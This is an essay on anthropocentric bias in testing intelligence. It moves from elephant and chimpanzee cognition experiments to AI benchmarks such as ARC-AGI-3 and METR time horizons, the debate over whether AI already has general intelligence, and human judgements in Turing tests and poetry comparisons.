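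Researchers tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. Indoors, they put fruit out of reach beyond the bars and supplied bamboo sticks. The elephants used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the walls, but never tried to get the fruit with them. Outdoors, the researchers hung a branch baited with fruit above the elephants' reach and provided objects to stand on, a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and an aluminium tub for the two older females.

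For six sessions Kandula never moved the cube towards the food. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times, including once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard. In later sessions he fetched it from a passageway where he couldn't see it from the entrance. When the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on that, and later he stood on a large ball. He also stacked two blocks, but his trunk was still several inches short of the food.

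Foerder and colleagues think earlier tests failed because they treated the trunk as a hand. An elephant also smells and feels with the tip of its trunk, which curls back and may close when it holds a stick. Reaching for food with a stick would be a little like having to close your eyes to pick something up. Elephants' habits fit this explanation, since they use tools mainly to care for their skin, and an extensive review found only one elephant that had used a trunk-held tool to get food.

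The explanation is plausible but untested, because the outdoor task also removed the bars and moved the food overhead. A better test would let elephants earn food by pressing a distant lever with a stick, without needing to smell or feel the food while holding the stick. If they still never used the stick, the explanation based on the trunk would be less convincing.

People also dispute whether Kandula showed insight. He already knew the cube as a toy, and his keepers had trained him to stand on a tub, but nobody had taught him to move an object and climb on it to reach food. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions of insight from animal studies, and they differ on the role of earlier learning. Some require a solution to appear suddenly, without trial and error, while one study of monkeys explains insight as the spontaneous combination of behaviours the animal already knows.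 Kandula's performance fits both definitions fairly well, but the second makes it less mysterious.

### Unequal help and imaginary humans

The stick task and the blue-mark test were each meant to measure one ability, but passing them also required particular senses or motives. The comparison between Ayumu and the students was flawed because the chimpanzee had more preparation.

Unequal preparation more often favours people. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins criticised studies that claim humans are socially more intelligent than apes (NPR, 2017). They object that such studies often compare children raised in Western homes with captive apes that have little experience of Western ways of interacting, and then test the two groups by different procedures. A child who follows a stranger's pointing finger has had years of practice, and an ape that hasn't may fail because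 of its upbringing.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner described a related mistake in how we judge the results, which he called *anthropofabulation*. It combines anthropocentrism, here meaning the use of human performance to define what counts as having an ability, with confabulation, an inflated story about how well humans perform. An animal then falls short of a standard that real people might not meet either.

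The dispute over Kandula shows how this could happen. A critic who denies that the elephant had insight because he had stood on things before should also deny it to a person who fetches a chair to reach a high shelf. That person has stood on chairs before too, and may not have reasoned it out in any deep way.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that when people and animals do the same thing, we should try to explain it the same way. In practice, this means testing real people on the same task and being as sceptical about their successes as about the animal's. Buckner later made a similar criticism of how people judge AI systems.

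### Can a failure always be excused?

The psychologist Euan Macphail held an extreme version of the view that tests may be unfair to some animals. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and argued that they had not established any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates. Animals perform differently on the tests, but he thought differences in what they perceive, how they move and what they want could account for this. He set humans apart because of language.

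Some apparent differences in intellect between species disappeared with further testing. In one kind of experiment, an animal learns that one of two options brings food, then the researcher repeatedly switches which one it is. Rats adjust faster as the switches continue. Fish did not improve in early experiments, but researchers later found training conditions under which goldfish did.

Macphail's hypothesis offers limited support for the view that human superiority is merely a product of human tests. It removes the ranking among non-human vertebrates but keeps humans above all of them. It is also open to the objection that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always find something unfair about a test that an animal failed.

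In the recent study *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, elephants could guarantee themselves a reward by covering both ends of a forked tube. One learned to do this fairly consistently after much experience, but the results were weak overall. According to the paper, the elephants may have understood the problem but not known how to cover both ends, or not been motivated to. These explanations may be true, but researchers could offer them just as easily after any failure.

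How much we can learn from an animal's failure depends on how often capable animals fail the same test. Suppose we initially think an animal is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that animals without it always fail. If the test is so awkward that 90% of capable animals also fail, a failure raises the probability that the animal lacks the ability from 50% to only about 53%. If only 10% of capable animals fail, the probability rises to about 91%.

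An animal's failure on a test is more informative if researchers check separately that the animal notices what matters, wants the reward and can make the necessary movements. They can also vary conditions that might make the test unfair. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman recommended this because nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but a researcher can test both over a wide range of hunger and see whether the difference in their performance ever disappears. If it persists under every condition that anyone has good reason to suspect, inability becomes the better explanation. Anyone who still blames the test should have to name the obstacle and predict what will happen when it is removed.

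Foerder and colleagues' tests of two female elephants show how hard it can be to draw a firm conclusion from an animal's failure. Both elephants reached for the food, so they wanted it, and their keepers had taught them to push large objects and to stand on the tub. Yet in 28 sessions they never moved the tub. These facts suggest that they couldn't solve the problem, but the younger one had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her adolescence. She therefore didn't fail because she had never been able to do it.

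*Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023) gives a similar example from octopuses. They learn slowly in many laboratory tasks, but some have learned within minutes to put out an aquarium's bright lights by squirting water at them. Motivation is a reasonable explanation for the difference because octopuses apparently dislike bright light, which is independent evidence that they were motivated. The forked-tube study offers no comparable evidence that its elephants lacked motivation.

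### Fairer, or less human?

Giving people more practice made the comparison with Ayumu better matched and changed who came first, but the criterion was still how accurately someone could remember five numerals. That criterion remained human in origin, since people invented the numerals and the task, but it didn't refer to people.

Replacing the stick with a cube, or accepting a scraped throat instead of a hand raised to the face, is a bigger change because it removes a requirement that suited animals with hands and had nothing to do with problem-solving or self-recognition. If we count such hidden requirements as part of a test's content, the content of the corrected versions is less human.

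Some human content comes from how researchers report the results. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts chimpanzees' working memory at the level of four- or five-year-old children. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, which describes a task that needed no extensive training, compares them to seven-year-olds. Both comparisons use children as the standard, however fair the tests were, and the gap between them suggests that an animal has no single equivalent human age. IQ scores have the same limitation, since they form a scale "relative only to the human population", as The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* puts it. Read and colleagues also estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, which we can test without deciding what a typical seven-year-old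 can do. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Ayumu's success on five numerals unless he remembers the whole display as a single picture, as Matsuzawa believes.

Fairer tests also don't settle which abilities count as intelligence. Hoffmann wants people to give up their anthropocentric view of intelligence, yet he assumes that a dog's remarkable sense of smell "is not intelligence". He may be right, but even a perfectly fair test of smell could show only that the dog is better at it than we are. We would still have to decide whether that ability counts as intelligence.

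## What do AI tests scored against people measure?

People who test AI also have to decide which abilities count as intelligence. François Chollet, whose tests use problems that people can solve, thinks testers can't decide this without referring to humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that an anthropocentric frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

### Chollet's case for a human yardstick

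Chollet separates intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers may have built in what they know about chess or given it almost unlimited practice. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in this way. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

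To make this comparison, a tester has to account for what each system knew at the start (its *priors*), its experience, and how far the new problems differ from familiar ones. The tester also has to state a *scope*, the range of tasks over which efficiency is measured.

The definition involves people through its scope, the range of problems it covers. Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, no system can be efficient over all possible problems. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, but the human body isn't general in any absolute sense, since it would be useless on the surface of Venus. He thinks the human mind is specialised too. People easily find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but are bad at finding the longest. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and more or less helpless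 in four.

This is a good argument that a test needs some scope, but not that the scope has to be human. Chollet chooses a human scope for the practical reason that, for now, it is the only one we can "meaningfully approach and assess". Animal researchers have sometimes managed to use another, for example by giving cleaner wrasse marks that looked like parasites. "Necessary" is too strong if it means that no other scope is possible, though Chollet may be right that we don't yet know how to test general ability over a very different range of tasks. He also says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and he expects that machines could exceed people in efficiency or in scope. The content of his standard is human, but he doesn't claim that people who aren't interested in human-like intelligence have to accept it.

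### How people enter ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning.

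The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the assumptions that objects persist and that some pursue goals. Chollet thinks people are born with this knowledge, so restricting the games to it is a way to control for prior knowledge.

People also determine which games are included. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and tested 414 candidate games, each on about ten people. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two players finished every level on the first attempt. When a game failed, its developers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised it.

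The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but its selection rule guarantees this by excluding any game that people couldn't solve, even if some machine could solve it easily. The figure also doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

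The score is human in content too. If *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and *a* is the number the AI system needed, the system's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where the ratio *h*/*a* counts as at most 1.15. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that finished only the first, using twice the human number of actions, would score 1/15 of 25%, or about 1.7%. A very low score can therefore hide some success.

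The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median because one lucky early choice in a level could produce a run that nobody else could match. Suppose the second-best player needed 16 actions, the median player 30 and an AI system 40. The same 40 actions would score 16% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. ARC Prize made this change along with raising the cap on level scores, and together the two changes raised the scores of both people and AI by only about half a percentage point.

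An action is anything that changes the game, so thinking isn't counted. The foundation calls its choice to measure actions instead of data, time, computing and risk an "opinionated decision". Training isn't counted either, although Chollet's definition makes experience important. The foundation tries to deal with this by keeping most of the games private and unlike existing ones. It thinks that AI models had seen a great deal of material resembling its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering.

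### From 0.5% to 99.9%

AI systems did extremely badly when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Six months later, one of them got nearly everything right under one set of conditions.

| Month in 2026 | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Official test at launch | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Verified by ARC Prize | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard harness | 62.7% |
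| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the other kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long.

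In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

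OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also showed a large difference between harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management and reasoning effort set to none, far more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

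ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It argues that a common interface is the fairest way to compare models from different companies, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard one. For comparing models with people, though, OpenAI's setup seems closer to the conditions the human players had, since they could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

In that setup, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and says Astra has now surpassed the human baseline. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

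People are still far more efficient than Astra when efficiency is measured by money or energy. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The test also poorly measures how far a system surpasses people. Because of the cap, a system that needs half as many actions as the median person gets the same credit as one that needs a tenth. Now that Astra has done so well on this test, ARC Prize plans harder ones, as it did after its earlier puzzles. Its stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human abilities is sensible, but a series built this way drops tasks once AI masters them and never includes tasks that people can't do. AI could therefore keep scoring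 low on new versions even if it had overtaken people at almost everything else.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparing action counts can reveal differences that success rates don't show, but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. A system that explored more than a person would and solved a game in an unusual order might have learned the game's rules better.

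The human baseline also depends on which people provide it. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI systems that play visual games, used human results from three sources. The results for ARC-AGI-3 came from first-time players drawn from the general public. Those for another set of games were the median scores of people recruited online, out of a pool of 106, and those for a set of visual puzzles came from 16 adults who all had university degrees. "Human level" therefore means something different in each case. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, raises the question of why the human baseline on the previous ARC test was so low, with only two to five people out of nine finding the intended solution. Passing such a baseline is an achievement, but a system that does so may still not outperform the people who solved the puzzle.

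### Failing for the wrong reason

The effect of the harness is one example of a wider problem, which is that a test score can misrepresent a system's abilities. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish a system's *performance*, how well it does on a task, from its *competence*, what it could do under ideal conditions. An anxious student may fail a test despite knowing the answers, while a student who cheats may pass without knowing any. Researchers readily suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are much slower to suspect that a model has failed despite being competent. They see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means holding the model to human standards without a good reason.

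One form of the bias is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, and people did better. But Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people. The comparison between Ayumu and the university students had the same flaw, except that the chimpanzee had the extra preparation.

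Other cases are harder to settle. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Some language models solved puzzles like this about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to keep count too, but say this probably hinders them less.

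Researchers can check this reply as they can check the excuses for animals' failures, by removing the supposed obstacle. In this case, they could give the model a tool for counting. OpenAI's experiment with the harness was this kind of check, and the score rose.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias *mechanistic chauvinism*, the tendency to dismiss a model's success because the model doesn't do the task as people do. On their view, a model's competence depends on how general its method is, not on how closely it resembles a human one. Suppose a model adds numbers by a method that no person uses, but the method works for numbers it has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf would say that it can add. They would not say so of a model that had memorised a huge table of sums, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

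They consider the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so we have no other standard to use. They agree that research probably has to begin with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If researchers required every feature an ability has in humans, they would settle by definition what they ought to find out by experiment.

### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

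METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on them. It then records how often an AI system completes each task and fits a curve to the results. The system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. This length is in human working time, and the system itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

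Suppose a system's odds of success halve every time the task length doubles. If its horizon is two hours, it has even odds on a two-hour task. Its odds are one to two on a four-hour task, a 33% chance of success, and four to one on a half-hour task, an 80% chance.

The scale's unit is human working time, and its size depends on whom METR times. A programmer who knows a piece of software may repair it in 20 minutes, while a capable programmer new to it might need two hours. If every timing were six times as long, every system's horizon would be six times as long too. But the order of the systems would stay the same, so the ranking depends much less than the numbers do on who is timed.

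The time a task takes a person doesn't always match how hard it is for a machine. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers almost instantly, while a person working by hand needs several minutes. People recognise a friend's face in a moment, but engineers needed decades to build machines that could do it well. METR's scale is informative because, among the tasks METR chose, AI systems generally fail more often at those that take people longer. This may not hold for other kinds of work.

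The method is hard to apply when systems succeed at nearly every task for which METR has human timings. To measure a one-month horizon, METR would need tasks that take people about a month, and would have to pay people to do them. Without such tasks, it has to extend the curve. Suppose a system completes 80% of the eight-hour tasks, the longest available. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, its horizon is 32 hours. If they fall to a quarter, it is 16 hours. Both curves agree at eight hours, so we can't tell which is right from the eight-hour results alone.

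In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks would solve the problem for a while. But a task that no person could ever complete has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the scale, even if several AI systems could do it and one did it better than the rest.

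### Guessing the next word

Developers choose some AI tasks for reasons unrelated to human abilities. For example, they train language models to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. They use this task because any text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to write them.

Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, ran two experiments to measure how well people predict the next token in a text. In one, people guessed the token, and the researchers counted the correct guesses. The other used people's probability judgements to estimate their *perplexity*, which is lower when a predictor gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A predictor that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten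 equally likely tokens. In both experiments, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that is now long out of date.

The models had far more practice at this task than any person has had, and people don't naturally read words divided into tokens. Chollet would attribute the models' skill to their training rather than to intelligence. But the result counts against the sceptic's expectation that people will win by any standard people write, because people set this task and even weak models beat them at it.

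Some have gone further and argued that by an objective measure GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already far more intelligent than people. They note that our tests contain only the tokens we care about. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a human reader cares most about the next word, but a model's training gives that word no more weight than "capital" after "the". Yet GPT-4 rivalled people even on the small set of questions that people had picked out. Proponents compare it to a novelist who wanted only to write better stories and ended up rivalling the leading scientists in every field, and they conclude that tests based on human interests greatly underestimate it.

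The argument is right that a model may have abilities that no one thought to test, but it is much less convincing as a case for measuring intelligence by token prediction. Counting every token equally is also a choice of weights, one that heavily favors common words and punctuation. The text isn't free of human content either, since people wrote most of it for other people to read. GPT-4's developers had also trained it further using ratings by human judges, so its skill at answering questions wasn't merely a by-product of prediction. Being far ahead on one task, even a rich one, doesn't establish general ability, and someone would still need a way to measure generality. One suggestion is to measure how efficiently a system narrows down a weighted range of possibilities, but this also requires choosing the weights, as universal intelligence does.

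### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. Their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), attributes resistance to this conclusion partly to anthropocentric bias. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the commentary and published replies, they start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They don't think there is an exact threshold, but they think some cases are clear: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

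We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

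Much of this evidence consists of written answers to set questions. Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that intelligence testing has long favoured written answers, especially in English-speaking countries, and that this has strongly influenced how people think about AI. A system trained on text is well placed to benefit from that preference. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so doing well on them doesn't entail general intelligence.

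Several philosophers replied to the commentary on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues reject the view that intelligence requires a body as anthropocentric, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, yet their definition refers to what humans can do, and some of that involves controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that the words "almost all" in their definition leave room for such exceptions, but someone would then have to decide which human tasks may be left out. Will Conner added that the charge of bias is unfair, because people who think intelligence needs a body are usually thinking of feedback from an environment, and many of them would readily call molluscs intelligent.

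Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. An enormous look-up table could hold a good reply to anything someone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We can infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because we know that a human brain produced it. Maudlin compared this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if we know that people have been working hard to make imitations.

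Maudlin is right that knowledge of how a system works is relevant evidence. But he also says that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do, and it is hard to know how much similarity is appropriate. Millière and Rathkopf would exclude a look-up table because its method isn't general, without asking whether it resembles ours. Chollet would exclude it because someone supplied all its answers in advance and it acquired no skill. Neither reason counts against a machine that learns by a general but inhuman method. Requiring similarity to people as well would need a separate argument, which the look-up table example doesn't provide.

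Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about whether intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need huge amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would consider the faster learner more intelligent, other things being equal. An olympiad medal is therefore strong evidence for anyone who thinks intelligence is the range of things a system can do, but Chollet would first want to know how the system trained. Judged by his kind of test, the commentary looked premature in March 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, and much more plausible in September.

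Other critics wanted to compare people and machines on equal resources. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that a person with as much memory, data and computing power would do at least as well as the machine, and suggested matching the two for energy and space. The contributor likened current comparisons to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. The proposed test is reasonable, and ARC Prize's estimate of what the brain's electricity would cost suggests that people would win it easily. But energy use is a different criterion from the range of tasks a system can do, so a machine could lose to people on energy and still beat them on range.

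Two more replies question the starting point. Kenny Easwaran doubts that Alan Turing, whom the commentary presents as an ally, would have assumed that humans have general intelligence. Turing defined a universal computing machine precisely, but Easwaran sees no clear sign that he applied the same idea to intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes some of the details but argues that the question itself is the bigger problem, and notes that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". If Chollet is right, human intelligence is general only over a limited scope. Whether a machine has general intelligence then depends on how much of that scope it must cover, and no further test result could settle that.

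### Rating the task instead of the person

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure AI systems without using a human score as the target. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or knowledge of a particular field it requires. Each rubric uses a scale that starts at 0 for no demand and goes up to 5 or more. A system's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

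Suppose a system has an ability of 3 in reasoning and 5 in knowledge. We would expect it to fail a question that requires 4 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge, and to correctly answer one that requires 2 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge. We would learn much less from its average score on a test, because that would depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

Unlike the difficulties in the Epoch Capabilities Index, these ratings don't depend on who takes the test. A question rated 4 for reasoning keeps that rating after a better model is released or a thousand people have tried it. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 language models and 63 tasks to predict success on individual questions. Their predictions were better than those of methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially when the tasks were new. This is evidence that the ratings capture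 something real about the questions.

The ratings still depend on people, who wrote the instructions and decided that there should be 18 scales. A language model applied the instructions, but it had learned what words such as "reasoning" mean from human text. Some of the scales are also defined in human terms. The knowledge scales describe their levels partly by stages of education, and the scale for the amount of work in a task refers to how long a person would need. An animal or an alien without a primary education might find a low-rated question extremely hard.

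Some of this human content could probably be removed. A scale for memory could count the items a task requires holding in mind, and a scale for smell could give the weakest concentration to be detected. A dog, a person and a machine could all take a test scored in those units, without any of them being the standard. Reasoning is harder to measure this way, because nobody has found a unit for it that works across many kinds of problem. We can count the steps in a proof, but a proof with a hundred routine steps may be easier to find than one with three steps that nobody had thought of for a century. Until someone finds a better unit, raters have to rely on descriptions of what makes reasoning hard, and the people who write those descriptions know mainly what is hard for people.

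## What do human judges measure when they rate quality?

When a test has an answer key, we can show that a judge got something wrong. There is no answer key for the beauty of a poem or the charm of a conversation, and the verdict is how someone responds. The sceptic's claim that superiority is local seems most convincing in these cases, because the evaluator's response appears to be what we are measuring.

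### Hume and the cask of wine

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume agreed that beauty exists only in the minds of people who respond to things. He still thought some responses were better than others, though his view of beauty seems to make them all equally good. He considered it as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton as to call a molehill as high as Tenerife.

Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how both could be true. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume called the ability to notice such small ingredients *delicacy* of taste.

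Finding the key in the barrel proved that the kinsmen had noticed something the others missed, but not that it made the wine worse. A drinker who liked a hint of iron could accept this and still enjoy the wine. Hume answers that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly everyone, unless something interferes. We don't trust a man with a fever to judge flavours, and Hume thought most people's judgement of art is impaired in similar ways.

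Hume thought a good judge has good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, and the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of those who do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, this means a consensus of qualified judges from different periods and cultures, since there are so few at any one time. Hume's example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's time.

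Critics have called Hume's standard of taste circular. If the best works are those that good judges admire, and good judges are those who admire the best works, we can't identify either. The usual reply is that we can recognise good judges by their five qualities without looking at what they admire. Hume says that whether a critic has these qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". For example, we can find out whether a critic has read many epics or is related to the author.

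The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply avoids the circle but leads to a regress, because someone has to judge whether a critic's taste is delicate enough and whether she has made the right comparisons. The problem is more serious for some of the qualities than for others. Recognising good sense in a critic seems to require some good sense, while a person without good taste can still discover that a critic is related to the author.

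One experiment fits Hume's view of practice fairly well. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers to choose between passages by people and by AI. When the AI was given only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the others chose the AI's writing in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. (The preference in the title is for AI trained on authors' books.) On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers' agreement about writing quality was 0.41 and the others' was 0.08. We can't tell from this agreement alone whether training helped readers notice the same things in the passages or whether they learned the same preferences from similar courses.

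### Which one is the person?

The Turing test also relies on judges' responses. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online. In each of the study's 1,023 games, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A system that judges couldn't tell from a person would win about half its games. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the people it competed with.

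GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a subdued 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, mostly answered in under five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. Without this persona, it won only 36% of its games. The model was the same, so its instructions on personality and style explain most of the difference. This supports Legg and Hutter's complaint that a machine may have to fake human weaknesses to pass.

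The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by their partner's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a partner human was that the partner didn't know something. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, about the same share as the much more capable GPT-4o, and some judges chose it because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

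Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and isn't a direct test of intelligence. They add that tricks alone can't explain the wins, because a model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Winning does require good conversation, but the judges were mostly deciding who sounded like a person, not who was more intelligent.

Researchers can check the judges' answers in this test because they know which partner was human. In an earlier version, judges talked to one partner at a time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that these judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. They recognized real people as human only 67% of the time, so about a third of their verdicts on real people were wrong.

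### Poems without their authors' names

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 study compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with the first five imitations of each poet that ChatGPT-3.5 produced, regardless of quality. In one experiment, readers saw five poems by a named poet mixed with five imitations and had to say which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the other experiment, readers rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and wit, and tended to prefer the imitations.

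Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the AI poems partly because they found them easier to understand. Most participants knew little about poetry, and about 90% read it a few times a year at most. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but rejects the claim in the study's title that AI poetry is indistinguishable from human poetry. He found that a simple rule correctly classifies about 88% of the poems. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes.

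Davis devised this rule after seeing the poems and didn't test it on new AI poems, but it correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human work. His rule shows that readers can miss a real difference, as most of the drinkers missed the iron.

Davis also thinks that one of Whitman's poems is incomparably better than its imitation. He calls this "close to being an objective truth", because we could measure how much richer and more sophisticated Whitman's poem is. But such measurements would not show that a richer poem is better, and Davis allows that someone might reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation.

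Readers can also dislike a famous human poet's work when they don't know who wrote it. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards showed his students thirteen poems without naming the authors. George Orwell, whom Davis quotes, was startled that a sonnet by John Donne disgusted one student while a sentimental ballad got a good reception. Orwell concluded that many lovers of poetry can't tell a good poem from a bad one. The result could equally mean that much of the admiration for Donne depended on his name.

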